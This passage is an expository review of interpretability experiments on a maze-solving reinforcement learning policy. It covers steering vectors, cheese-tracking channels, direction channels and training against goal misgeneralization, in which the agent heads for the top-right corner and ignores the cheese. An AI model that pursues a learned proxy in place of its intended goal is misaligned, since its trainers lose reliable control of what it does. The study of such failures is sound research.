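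The map also gives little evidence about the mouse's target. A square halfway to the corner gets a high score because the mouse passes through it, whether or not the mouse would stop there. The path to a square just off the route shares nearly all its steps with the route, so that square scores well too. The map therefore supports the claim that the mouse's default route runs toward the top right, but either a target in the corner or a preference for certain directions would produce that route.

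### The top-right vector

A more direct way to study the pull is to strengthen it from inside the network. The idea came from an observation by Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, who noticed that the mouse goes to the top right more readily when the open squares extend closer to the extreme corner. Turner turned this into a procedure:

1. Take a maze and make a copy with an added corridor that leads to the extreme top-right corner.
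2. Run the network on both images, with the mouse on its starting square and the cheese in the same place.
3. Record the 32,768 activations about halfway through the network in each case, and subtract those for the original maze from those for the opened one. The difference is the top-right vector.
4. Let the mouse move through the original maze, and add the vector to the activations at every step.

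The formula in the later paper's main text reverses Turner's order of subtraction and omits the cheese from the opened maze. This is probably a slip, because the paper's appendix uses Turner's order. Adding the reversed vector would also be the same as subtracting Turner's vector, which has no effect.

On the starting square, the result of step 4 follows from arithmetic. If the activations are A in the original maze and B in the opened one, adding the vector gives A + (B − A) = B, so the network behaves exactly as if the corridor were there. Once the mouse moves, the activations change but the vector doesn't, so the sum may no longer match the activations for any real maze.

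Adding the vector still worked. In the maze where the mouse had gone down the right-most column into a dead end, it now went up to the corner. Across 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that adding the vector made the policy more likely at the decision square to take the branch to the corner. Turner had given the idea a 30% chance of working. This was the first version he tried, so he didn't select it from many attempts, although an earlier search for other vectors of this kind had found nothing.

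The vector contains no directions from the dead end to the corner in a particular maze, and the rest of the network is unchanged. The policy could therefore already make the last few moves to the corner, but didn't favour them without the vector.

The size of the effect depended only loosely on how much of the vector Turner added. In the same maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect, and adding all of it had a strong one. Adding five times the vector had little more effect than adding it once. At ten times, most of the mouse's moves were still the same as in the unmodified network, and at twenty times the policy broke down and favoured moving down and left. In small mazes the vector usually had less effect, and in one it had none.

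Subtracting the vector did nothing. This is puzzling if the vector represents the strength of the policy's pull toward the corner, because subtracting it should then weaken that pull. Mini and colleagues suggest a similar interpretation, in which the policy tracks the priority of going to the top right and the vector raises that priority. Turner wrote that he wished he knew why subtraction failed.

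The vector may mostly encode "there is an open corridor here", since the two images differ only near the corner and information has not spread far by halfway through the network. This more modest interpretation would explain the difference between adding and subtracting the vector. Adding it makes the network respond as though there were an opening. Subtracting it removes an opening where there is already a wall, so the network has nothing new to respond to. The researchers proposed a similar explanation for the cheese vector, which works when subtracted but has little effect when added. If the network already detects the cheese, more of the same signal may not matter.

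Transfers between mazes let us compare the two interpretations. A general priority should send the mouse to the corner of any maze, while a signal about a corridor should draw it to where the corridor was in the source maze. Turner found that the vector from maze 0 took the mouse to the corner in maze 2. In maze 28, the same vector made the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. When he added the vector from maze 1 in the much larger maze 60, the mouse went to the centre.

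Maze 1 is only 3 by 3 squares, so with padding around it, its top-right corner is close to the middle of the image, which is roughly where the mouse went in maze 60. This fits the corridor interpretation well and is hard to explain with a general priority. But this is only one pair of mazes, and neither interpretation fits the up-and-then-right path in maze 28 particularly well. Applying vectors from mazes of many sizes to one large maze would distinguish between the two interpretations, because under the corridor interpretation the mouse's destination should shift with the size of the source maze.

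Turner also found that he could add the top-right vector and subtract the cheese vector at the same time and get both effects. So the influences of the cheese and the corner are at least partly separate at this layer. If the network had combined them into a single choice of destination by then, we would expect the two changes to interfere.

### Networks trained with other cheese regions

The pull varies widely among the 15 networks. According to Turner, cheese doesn't affect network 1's decisions, and network 2 rarely moves towards it. By contrast, he shows network 14 heading for the cheese from across the maze.

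Langosco and colleagues trained networks with the cheese placed in regions from 1 to 16 squares wide, then tested them on mazes with the cheese anywhere. Networks trained with wider regions did better, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since going to the corner is a poor way to find cheese in a large region.

Widening the region puts the cheese further from the corner in large mazes and removes the restriction in small ones. For network 15, the region covers every maze up to 15 by 15 squares, so the cheese in those mazes could be anywhere. The improvement may come mainly from these unrestricted mazes, but comparing the networks can't show whether it does.

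In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied training more cleanly. They trained new networks on mazes of 13 by 13 squares, with the cheese in the top-left corner of most levels and at a random position in the rest. Their networks resemble the one in the original maze experiments, but their mazes differ. Each square had a 25% chance of being a wall, so routes could form loops and some cheese was unreachable.

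With ordinary training, the networks went to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. They could still navigate, since they reached the corner whether or not the cheese was there. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Location seems harder to train away as a substitute for the goal in the maze than in CoinRun, although the two games differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

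A simple bound helps explain why the pull persists. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible return on a level is 1, and going to the corner is wrong on a proportion α of levels, then a policy that ignores the cheese but is otherwise perfect loses at most 1 on each of those levels, and at most α on average. If α is 0.01, training has to distinguish between policies whose average returns differ by no more than 1%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this bound to prove a theorem, which shows only that a corner-seeking policy *can* score almost as well as an optimal one. Whether training produces such a policy depends on what the network learns most easily.

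The same study also tested training methods that look for levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible return and the current policy's return. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods select such levels more often. Every version tested sent the mouse to the cheese when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner. With no such levels at the start, the approach still worked if the program that edited levels could move the cheese. So a network of this type doesn't have to develop a strong pull toward the corner.

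The researchers also mapped performance by cheese position, using 122 levels that had the same walls and starting square and differed only in where the cheese was. This avoids the problem with the earlier plot of 10,000 mazes. With better training methods or more varied levels, the mouse succeeded at more positions, though it still failed at some. Each map comes from a single trained network. The same test on network 5 would rule out maze size as an explanation for its decline in performance, though the length of the walk to the cheese would still vary.

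### What a directional bias can and can't explain

The simplest spatial heuristic would be a fixed directional bias. Suppose the policy assigned a probability of 0.4 each to up and right, and 0.1 each to left and down, whatever the maze looked like. At many forks, this mouse would take the branch that starts out toward the corner. It would ignore the cheese, and it would often get stuck in dead ends, because the only way out of a dead-end corridor that runs up or right is to go back down or left. Much of the real mouse's behavior looks like this when it passes the cheese by.

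The pull toward the corner becomes a problem in corridors that lead away from it. In a 25 by 25 maze, the mouse has to move up 24 squares and right 24 squares to reach the corner, so the shortest possible path has 48 steps. Each move left or down requires an extra move in the opposite direction, so a path of 68 steps includes 10 moves left or down. In a winding maze, several of them may come in a row.

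The mouse with the fixed bias would struggle in a maze where the only way forward is a straight corridor that runs left for six steps. It is four times as likely to step right as left, and its attempts to move up or down run into the walls. Once it has taken the first step into the corridor, its chance of reaching the far end before returning to the entrance is (4 − 1)/(4⁶ − 1), or 1 in 1,365. The trained networks can't be behaving like this. Network 1 earned reward only by reaching the corner square, so it had to learn to get through such corridors.

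The policy has no memory, so it can't follow a rule such as "keep going until the next fork". Halfway along the corridor, the image is the same whichever end the mouse came in by. To get through, the policy has to favour left on every square of the corridor, and it can only determine this from the layout of the walls, including walls well beyond the corridor. The bias toward the top right must therefore work together with some computation about which corridors lead where. In a maze without loops, that computation could work without tracing a route to the corner, by repeatedly closing off dead ends until only the path between the mouse and the corner was left open.

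## Channels that mark the position of the cheese

To turn towards the cheese at a decision square, the policy needs information about where the cheese is. The image contains this information as a few yellow pixels. Mini and colleagues looked for it in a layer roughly halfway through the network and found eleven channels whose high values move with the cheese. They then tested whether these channels affect where the mouse goes, as they must if they represent its target.

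### One cell and its surroundings

The network consists of three similar blocks followed by the dense layers. Each block begins with a convolutional layer and a pooling step, which halves the width and height of the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Each block then has two residual units, which use two more convolutional layers each to compute an adjustment and add it to their input. The eleven channels are in the second block, just after its first residual unit, so eight of the network's 15 convolutional layers come before them.

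By then, the network has pooled twice and reduced the 64 by 64 pixels to 16 by 16 cells in each of its 128 channels, so each cell corresponds to 4 by 4 pixels. The game grid is 25 squares wide, so a cell covers about 1.6 squares in each direction and the cells don't line up with the squares of the maze. One cell may include part of a corridor and part of the wall beside it, and a 3 by 3 maze is only about two cells wide. A high value in one cell can mark a small area of the maze, but not always a single square.

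Activity at this depth is also mostly local, because each convolutional layer spreads information by only one cell. Mini and colleagues calculated that, by the halfway point, a pixel in the top-left corner of the image can affect 5 by 5 cells, or 25 of the 256 in each channel, and a pixel in the middle can affect 10 by 10.

By the same numbers, a cell in the middle of the grid depends only on an area about 10 cells (roughly 16 squares) wide, which covers the whole of a small maze. In a 25 by 25 maze, however, no activation at this layer can depend on both ends of the maze, so none can encode the whole of a long route across it. If the policy computes a route from a distant square to the cheese, it has to finish that computation in later layers.

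### Eleven channels picked by eye

Peli Grietzer found the first of these channels, channel 55, while looking through those that change when the cheese disappears from the maze. Its values were positive at the cheese, normally around 0.6, and mostly around −0.2 elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse's pursuit of the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and he noticed no other effect on its behaviour.

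Grietzer and Turner then inspected all 128 channels while moving the cheese. In channels 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113, the high values visibly followed it.

It isn't surprising that some channels follow the cheese, since any channel that responds to yellow will do so. The eleven channels were chosen by eye, which finds only those with an obvious pattern. Many others could each carry a weak signal about the cheese that nobody would notice in a picture, so we can't take eleven as an estimate of how many channels carry information about it.

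Separate channels for the target may also be specific to games with only one thing to find. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network with five convolutional layers, trained on another Procgen game, in which the agent collects up to three coloured keys and then a gem. The student put each of these four objects in turn at the end of the same T-shaped maze and compared the channels' average activity.

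The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. In two of the later convolutional layers, activity over an episode had an average correlation above 0.93 between objects. Adding a constant to all the activations in a layer could change which object the agent went for. The agent normally collected the blue key first 93% of the time, but adding 4.8 throughout one layer made it collect the green key first 94% of the time. A network can therefore tell several targets apart without a separate set of channels for each.

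### Activations from another maze

Mini and colleagues hypothesised that the eleven channels affect the mouse's moves only by passing on the position of the cheese in the image. If so, replacing their activations with those from another maze with the cheese in the same place shouldn't change the mouse's moves.

The researchers tested this by resampling. They ran the network on an unrelated maze with the cheese at the same position and stored the activations of the eleven channels. They then ran the network on the original maze, replacing the activations of those eleven channels with the stored ones and leaving the other 117 channels alone. For comparison, they did the same with mazes that had the cheese somewhere else. The method adapts causal scrubbing, which tests a claim about what a computation depends on by randomising everything else.

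In 200 mazes, resampling the channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The margins of error are about 7 and 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. The channels carry information about the cheese's position, and later layers use it.

We shouldn't expect the first figure to be close to 100%, because the new position may be along the same branch as the old one, or the policy may favour the branch to the corner in both cases. The individual examples support the second possibility. The mouse went to the new position when the activations came from a maze with cheese near the top right, but it usually still headed for the top right when they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, just as it often ignores real cheese far from the corner.

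Mini and colleagues interpret the 11% as a sign that the channels also have a weak influence unrelated to the cheese's position. Some of it may come from cases where the policy gives two moves nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.46 and 0.45, so almost any disturbance can change which one is more probable. Resampling eleven unrelated channels and counting how often the preferred action changes would show how common this is.

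The researchers did run such a control for a different measure. In 30 mazes, they calculated how much resampling changed the action probabilities on each open square and took the average:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese matters for the cheese-tracking channels and hardly at all for the others, as the hypothesis predicts. But if the eleven channels carried only the cheese's position, the 0.88% shift should have been zero. It is about 70% of the shift seen with the cheese elsewhere, and larger than either figure for the control channels. Turner thought the results were a bit weaker than he would expect from the hypothesis.

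Mini and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that they had probably picked channels with an unusually large effect on the mouse's moves, so disturbing these in any way would have more effect than disturbing random channels. They support this with one comparison. Resampling channel 55 alone shifted the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, while for channel 52, chosen at random, both figures were 0.06%. Such a choice of channels could explain why the 0.88% is higher than the control figures, but not why it is above zero.

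The second explanation is that the average hides large changes at a few squares. A 13 by 13 maze has 97 open squares, and most are in corridors with only one sensible way to go. If resampling completely reversed the mouse's choice at the decision square and changed nothing else, the average would move by only about 1%. A reader of the March 2023 post suggested giving more weight to the squares the mouse visits most.

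This is a good reason to trust the decision-square test more than the averages, but it applies to both columns of the table. An average shift of 0.88% could also hide a complete reversal at one important square, and judging by the 11% figure, this sometimes happens. The cheese's position is probably the main thing the channels contribute at a decision square, but not the only one.

### Moving the marker by hand

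A much smaller change can also redirect the mouse. Turner suspected that the mouse would follow if he moved the positive values in channel 55. To test this, Mini and colleagues clamped a single cell of the channel, setting it to +5.5 at every step, and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that cell.

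A value of 5.5 is about nine times what the cheese normally produces in this channel. The researchers chose it by trying different values in one maze, and it also worked in others.

Replacing the entire channel with −0.2 everywhere except at the target gave much the same result. The mouse was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because this version also erased it from the channel. The exact pattern of negative values therefore seems to matter little, partly because the next residual unit begins by turning all negative values into zeros. The negative values can still get past that unit, because it adds its result to the original input.

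In the maze where the researchers had tuned the edit, the mouse reliably followed the marker in the top half but not in the bottom half. In some mazes, the edit didn't change the most probable path. When the edit failed, the mouse usually went towards the top right, as before. One of the researchers guessed, without calculating, that editing eleven activations in the largest mazes would bring the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

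To test this more systematically, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and aimed the edit at each open square in turn. They scored each attempt by its normalized path probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

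Averages of 0.647 and 0.695 mean that the mouse would rarely walk straight to many of the squares. For an even chance of walking a 20-step path without a mistake, the score has to be about 0.966. The small gain from ten additional channels suggests that they largely duplicate what channel 55 contributes.

The researchers found that an edit strength of +5.5 worked best for one channel, +2.3 for a set of seven and +1.0 for all eleven. The more channels they edited, the less each one had to change, which is also what we would expect if later layers add up several versions of the same signal.

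The mouse was harder to redirect the further the target lay from the path between its starting square and the top-right corner. With seven channels edited, the average score was about 0.9 for squares on that path and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it. Part of this decline arises because even the unmodified policy rarely goes to squares far from the path. The ratio of the edited policy's score to the unmodified policy's score was above 1 at every distance. So the marker attracts the mouse throughout the maze, but often too weakly to divert it from its usual route.

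The score also fell as mazes got larger. A large maze has more squares far from the usual route, and these lower its average. In the March 2023 post, the team had instead gotten the impression from a few examples that larger mazes allowed more redirection.

Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than any of the edits. The researchers concluded that the network has mechanisms for tracking cheese besides the eleven channels. This is likely, since they picked the channels by eye. But the edits were also crude. They put one high value in one cell, whereas real cheese produces moderate values in several neighbouring cells, with a different pattern in each channel. It would be fairer to copy the values of all eleven channels from a maze with cheese at the target, and then measure how much stronger the effect of the real cheese still was.

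Edits with such high values may also work because of how the later layers respond to extreme inputs, without reproducing what the network normally does. In the game with coloured keys, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that most successful edits of this kind needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. For the maze policy, resampling is the better evidence on this point because all its activations come from real mazes. Clamping shows how little has to change to redirect the mouse.

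### The cheese vector

The cheese vector doesn't depend on anyone's choice of channels, because it changes the whole layer. Let A(m, c, x) be the 32,768 activations for a maze with walls m, cheese at c and the mouse at x. If s is the starting square and ∅ means that there is no cheese, the vector is

V = A(m, c, s) − A(m, ∅, s).

Mini and colleagues calculated V once for each maze and subtracted it at every step, so the later layers received A(m, c, x) − V.

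As with the top-right vector, the subtraction is guaranteed to give A(m, ∅, s), the activations without cheese, only when the mouse is on the starting square. Mini and colleagues illustrate what can happen elsewhere with an imaginary network that has only two activations at this layer. If the activations on the starting square are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, the vector is (1, 1). If they are (0, 0) when the mouse is on another square, subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), which the network might never produce by itself.

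Activity at this layer is local, so the subtraction is still exact in some cases. The cheese's effect on a cell can depend on the mouse's position only if the mouse is close enough to affect that cell too. The mouse and the cheese can affect the same cell only if they are within about 10 cells (16 squares) of each other both horizontally and vertically. If the mouse started further away than that and is still further away, subtracting the vector removes exactly what the cheese contributed. The experiment is therefore a real test only when the mouse is closer to the cheese, but in a maze up to about 16 squares wide, that includes every square except the starting one.

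Over 100 mazes, the median probability of a move towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The branch to the corner became much more probable, while the probabilities of other actions, such as going back, hardly changed. The probability of going for the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. When the researchers instead added random numbers of similar size to the activations, the mouse's moves became incoherent, so the cheese vector doesn't work simply by damaging the policy.

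Adding the vector had almost no effect, and the vector from maze 0 did nothing in maze 3. Both results count against their first idea, that the vector contained a general motivation to seek cheese. If it did, adding it should make the mouse more eager, and the vector from one maze should work in any other. The first result is weaker evidence than the second, because the policy already gave the move towards the cheese a probability of at least 0.81 in half the mazes, which left little room for an increase.

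Grietzer proposed that the vector affects only the detection of cheese at a particular place. If so, it should also work in a different maze with the cheese in the same position. The vector from maze 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in maze 795, which has different walls but the same cheese position. Vectors often transferred even when the cheese was up to two squares away in each direction. This makes sense because a two-square shift moves the pattern by little more than one cell, so much of it still overlaps.

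If the vector only hid the cheese, the policy should act as it does in the same maze without cheese. The maps of the mouse's preferred moves in these two cases were practically identical in mazes 0 and 12, but differed in maze 7 and a few others. Mini and colleagues therefore describe hiding the cheese as an approximation of what the vector does. One would expect such differences where the mouse and the cheese are close enough to affect the same cells.

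Adding the cheese vector might do nothing because the network has no use for a second signal. That explanation is harder to reconcile with the clamping experiment, where a value of 5.5 worked better than the normal 0.6. The two results may be compatible because the clamped cell had to make up for ten other channels, which either still marked the cheese's real position or had no cheese to mark. Adding small multiples of the vector to a maze without cheese would show the strength above which the signal has no further effect.

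A reader suggested subtracting a cheese vector at different layers to find where the network begins to plan its moves. Subtracting it from the pixels would remove the cheese from the image, and the subtraction should keep working in later layers as long as the network is mainly decoding the image. Planning would have begun at the layer where the subtraction stops working.

It would be hard to distinguish planning from the spread of information with that test. In later layers, the effects of the mouse, the walls and the cheese overlap over increasingly large areas, so the subtraction will become less accurate even if the network only combines a few spatial cues. If the subtraction failed in a later layer, that would show that the network had started to combine the cheese's position with other information, which any account of its behaviour would predict.

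### A belief about the cheese or a motivation to seek it

A reader commenting on the March 2023 post by Mini and colleagues questioned whether channel 55 was part of a motivation, and thought it was at least as likely to be a belief about where the cheese is. When someone moves the cheese, an agent that wants it should update its belief about the cheese's location and keep wanting it. Channel 55 changes when the cheese moves, so it seems more like a belief.

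One answer from the team was that different channels seem to start slightly different cheese-seeking computations, each under its own conditions. Clamping channel 88 had much the same effect as clamping channel 55, but the effect of channel 42 was confined to certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Ulisse Mini also used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to the output, and found signs that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently.

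Turner used "motivation" as shorthand for the whole computation that draws the mouse to the cheese, so he counted changing where the network locates the cheese as one way of changing the motivation. He added that any motivation must eventually break down into operations that don't look like motivation, and that someone could ask at each one where the real motivation is.

The reader accepted this but thought the distinction mattered for controlling more capable systems. If an agent makes complicated plans, we can't reliably predict which change to its beliefs would make it, say, put the red balls in the blue basket. Changing its values might work better, if the agent has a separate part that contains them. Turner agreed that editing beliefs wouldn't give reliable control of such agents. His main interest was how training builds motivations, and control was secondary.

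Much of this disagreement arises because Turner and the reader use one word for different things. Turner means the whole process that turns the image into a move, while the reader was asking about one step in it. The experiments fit the reader's description of that step better. When the resampled activations put the cheese far from the corner, the mouse often ignored it. The channels therefore supply a position, and how strongly the mouse pursues it depends at least partly on later layers. The limited effect of channel 42 also fits this explanation, since later layers could use the cheese's position in some parts of the maze and not in others.

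The critic offers a further test of the reader's view, because it forecasts reward from the same earlier layers but doesn't control the mouse. If a clamped marker also changed the forecast the way real cheese does, the channels would be supplying the same information to two computations with different functions. It would then be more natural to call them a belief than part of a motivation.

### From the marker to a route

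The eleven channels meet the definition of a represented target, but the evidence is not equally strong for all positions. It is strongest for targets near the mouse's usual route and near the top right, and weak for targets in the far corners of large mazes.

A high value in one cell of channel 55 marks a position but contains no information about walls. The mouse still reaches the marked area through the corridors, so later layers must combine the marker with information about the maze. The researchers wrote in March 2023 that they didn't yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels.

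Later layers could do this in at least two ways. They could find a route by computing which exit from each square leads to the marker. Or they could use only information about which exits are open, and favour the one that points most directly towards the marker. The two methods will usually give the same move when the marked area is nearby or lies along the mouse's usual route, which is also where clamping works best. They differ on squares where the only path to the marker starts in the opposite direction. The average scores don't separate these squares from the rest, so we can't use them to determine which method the policy uses.

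The game with coloured keys provides a rough comparison. In *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the student trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a layer's activations. A probe identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy in one of the convolutional layers, but with only 76.8% in the second dense layer. Accuracy for the direction of the next move was highest in that dense layer, at 67.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The student interprets this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers determine how to move.

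The division is less clear than that suggests, because the probe for direction already reached 63.6% in the same convolutional layer where the target was easiest to read. A probe also can't show how the network arrived at the direction, since it could read the direction whether the network had traced a route or followed a simple spatial cue.

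## Channels that signal which way to move

The last convolutional layer is a natural place to look for the result of combining the cheese's position with the layout of the walls, since only the dense layers separate it from the action probabilities. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, Betley (2023) found direction channels there, each with a total activity that is associated with a particular move, such as up or right. The study, Betley's final project for the ARENA training programme, used the same network as Mini and colleagues.

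### Two mazes that differ by one wall

Betley began with two mazes that differed only in the position of one wall. The path to the cheese started upwards in one maze and to the right in the other. Parts of the network with the same activations in both mazes could not signal which of those moves to make, so Betley looked for parts whose activations changed a lot.

Channel 121 had the strongest effect. The layer's last step turns negative numbers into zeros, so Betley added up the channel's values. The sum was 36.7 when the path led up and 1.9 when it led right. Rotating the two mazes gave six more. The path led up in only one of these, and there the sum was 35.3. In the other five, it was between 1.4 and 10.4.

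Betley used the same eight mazes to label the ten channels with the largest effects by direction. The labels were up for channels 121 and 71, right for 73, left for 80 and 112, and down for 17 and 123. The other three each got two labels: down or left for 21, up or left for 35, and up or right for 7. The eight mazes are nearly identical, so they are weak evidence for these labels, and Betley confirmed only those of channels 121 and 73 in random mazes.

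Betley tested channel 121 in 25 by 25 mazes, 1,000 with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 region used in training and 1,000 with it elsewhere. In each maze, Betley put the mouse on a random square from which it could move up. A high sum for the channel indicated that the path to the cheese led up in both sets, but more reliably when the cheese was in the training region. In that set, the path almost certainly led up when the sum was above 30.

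### When the cheese and the corner require different moves

Decision squares are more informative because the channel can't point to both destinations there. Betley collected mazes in which the mouse was on a decision square and the channel's sum was above 30. Betley then compared the mouse's most probable move with the moves that led to the cheese and to the corner. The sample for channel 121 had 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with it elsewhere.

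| Channel and its move | Position of the cheese | Move leads to cheese, mouse makes it | Move leads to corner, mouse makes it | Move leads to cheese, mouse doesn't make it | Move leads to corner, mouse doesn't make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121, up | Training region | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 121, up | Elsewhere | 34.7% | 60.4% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| 73, right | Training region | 98% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
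| 73, right | Elsewhere | 33% | 65% | 0% | 2% |

When channel 73 was high, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes, both in the set with cheese in the training region and in the set with cheese elsewhere. Going right nearly always led to the cheese in the first set, but it did so in only about a third of the second set and led to the corner in the rest. When channel 121 was high, the mouse went up in 99.7% of mazes in the first set and 95.1% in the second, but up was the way to the cheese in only 39.1% of the second set.

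Betley concludes that the dense layers respond to a high value in the same way wherever the cheese is, while the destination the channel points to changes. If so, goal misgeneralization in these mazes arises in the direction channels or in the layers that feed them, and the dense layers only pass the error on. Betley also found that the further the cheese was from the corner, the less likely channel 121 was to show the path to it and the less likely the mouse was to reach it.

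The contrast between the two sets is probably exaggerated. As Betley notes, decision squares are on average closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region, and the comparison doesn't control for this. A channel that worked equally well everywhere at short range would still do worse in the second set.

The mouse's response to channel 121 also depended slightly on where up led. With the cheese outside the training region, it failed to go up in 11% of the mazes where up led to the cheese, but in under 1% of those where up led to the corner. Other parts of the network may have been pulling it towards the corner. But channel 73 shows a slight difference in the opposite direction, so the effect may be specific to channel 121.

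### Switching channels off

These results are correlations, so the mouse might go up for some other reason that also raises channel 121. Betley therefore set the whole channel to zero and ran the mouse through 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. A mouse that starts in the bottom left should need to go up less often in these mazes, so a channel that often favours going up might hinder the mouse more than it helps. Betley used 15 by 15 mazes because the mouse rarely reaches cheese in that corner of a 25 by 25 maze.

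Zeroing the channel raised the share of mazes where the mouse found the cheese from about 40% to 52%. Only the modified policy found it in 15.7% of mazes, and only the original did in 3.5%. Both found it in 36.6%, and neither did in 42.2%. These figures add up to 98%, so the table leaves something out or contains an error. Even if only the original policy had found the cheese in the missing 2%, the modified policy would still be well ahead.

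This is clear evidence that channel 121 affects where the mouse ends up. Betley also takes it as clear evidence that high values in the channel cause the mouse to go up, but that is less certain because the experiment counted pieces of cheese found, not upward moves. Any edit that weakened the pull towards the top right could help the mouse in these mazes. Zeroing channel 73 would be a good control. The mouse has to move right to reach this cheese, so if the channels work as labelled, it should find the cheese less often with channel 73 zeroed.

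Subtracting the top-right vector halfway through the network did nothing, but removing a single channel near the end apparently weakened the mouse's pull towards the corner. Whatever causes that pull may be easier to remove once the network has turned it into a preference for particular moves.

Removing more channels did not have a proportionally larger effect. Betley zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important in the original pair of mazes and mapped the policy's preferred moves in one maze. Many of them changed, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. Betley inferred that the information is spread over many channels, but also called this test "not very good". Channel 7, for example, normally ranges from about 20 to 55, so zeroing it gives the dense layers an input they don't otherwise receive. Resampling, which Mini and colleagues used on the cheese-tracking channels, would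 avoid that problem.

### Adding up the pushes

Betley hypothesises that the network contains many components, each of which responds to different inputs and pushes the mouse in a particular direction. Channel 121 is one of them. The dense layers add up the pushes towards the cheese and those towards the corner, and the mouse goes in the direction with the larger total.

In the simplest version, each move gets a score *z* equal to the sum of the pushes for it. The network converts scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so the odds between two moves depend on the difference between their scores:

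P(up) / P(right) = e^(*z*_up − *z*_right).

Suppose the cheese is up and the corner is to the right. Two components push the mouse up with strengths 2.0 and 0.5, and two push it right with strengths 1.2 and 1.0. The scores are 2.5 for up and 2.2 for right, so up is about 1.35 times as probable as right. Without the strongest component, the scores are 0.5 and 2.2, and right becomes about 5.5 times as probable as up. But if another ten components each push up with strength 0.5, removing the strongest one leaves scores of 5.5 and 2.2, and the mouse still almost always goes up. Removing one channel can therefore change where the mouse goes in some mazes, while removing several can make no difference in others.

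The dense layers may not simply add the channels' effects, because they can make the effect of one channel depend on another. We could test this by zeroing channels 121 and 71 separately and then together. If the effects are additive, the change in log-odds from zeroing both should equal the sum of the changes from zeroing each one. Betley did not test this, so additivity remains a plausible guess.

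A reader of Betley's post recognised the hypothesis as a shard-theory account. Betley agreed, but hadn't had shard theory in mind.

It is unclear why a channel that points reliably to the cheese in training should point to the corner elsewhere. Betley's self-described wild guess is that the network first learned to go to the corner, then gradually learned to go to the cheese, and that training ended before the old tendency had disappeared. Training ran for a fixed number of steps and did not stop at perfect accuracy, but the guess doesn't require it to. Once the mouse always finds the cheese in training, removing a tendency that no longer does any harm there would gain little reward. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training would show whether the channels pointed to the corner first.

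The additive hypothesis describes how the network combines conflicting signals, but not how it produces them. Channel 121's activation could be high because earlier layers have traced a path that starts upwards, or because the walls and the cheese near the mouse match a pattern the network learned in training. The dense layers could add up either kind of signal in the same way.

### A route or the nearby walls

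The original pair of mazes isn't enough to determine how far the channel's information reaches. A wall right beside the mouse can change the correct first move, but it would also change a channel that responds only to which neighbouring squares are open. A proper test would need many such pairs, with the crucial wall at increasing distances from the mouse.

Betley's larger samples rule out the simplest local explanation, that channel 121 just registers an opening above the mouse. In the test on random squares, the mouse could always move up, yet the channel's activity still depended on whether moving up led to the cheese.

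The decision squares provide stronger evidence. In all 2,000 mazes where channel 121 was above 30, up led either to the cheese or to the corner. Many decision squares have another exit that leads back towards the start or into a side branch, and in a winding maze that exit will sometimes be the upper one. If the channel were high for any promising upward corridor, it should occasionally have been high at those squares too. Unless such squares are very rare, the channel must depend on something about where the corridors lead.

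Betley selected only mazes where the channel's value was high, so the results show that a high value reliably indicates that the path leads up, but not that the channel is high whenever the path leads up. A simple rule that responded only in easy cases, such as cheese directly above the mouse at the end of a short corridor, would also do very well on this test. A more revealing test would select mazes in which the cheese is above the mouse but the path to it starts to the right, and check which of channels 121 and 73 is higher.

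Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report a small experiment of this kind on one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. In a maze without cheese, the policy gave moving up a probability of more than 80%, which could have reflected a preference for moving up or for reaching the corner. They then built a maze in which the mouse could go up or left, but only left brought it closer to its destination. The policy chose left with a probability of 96%. A fixed preference for up and right can't explain this, but a single maze doesn't show how far ahead the policy has to account for the walls.

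The direction channels don't seem to contain a plan for the whole journey. Betley found high values in channel 121 only around the mouse, and so considered it enough to look at the sum of the channel's values. By contrast, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes channels that store future moves by location in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The maze policy might still work out a longer route in other channels and pass on only the first step, which is all it needs because it starts afresh from the image after every move.

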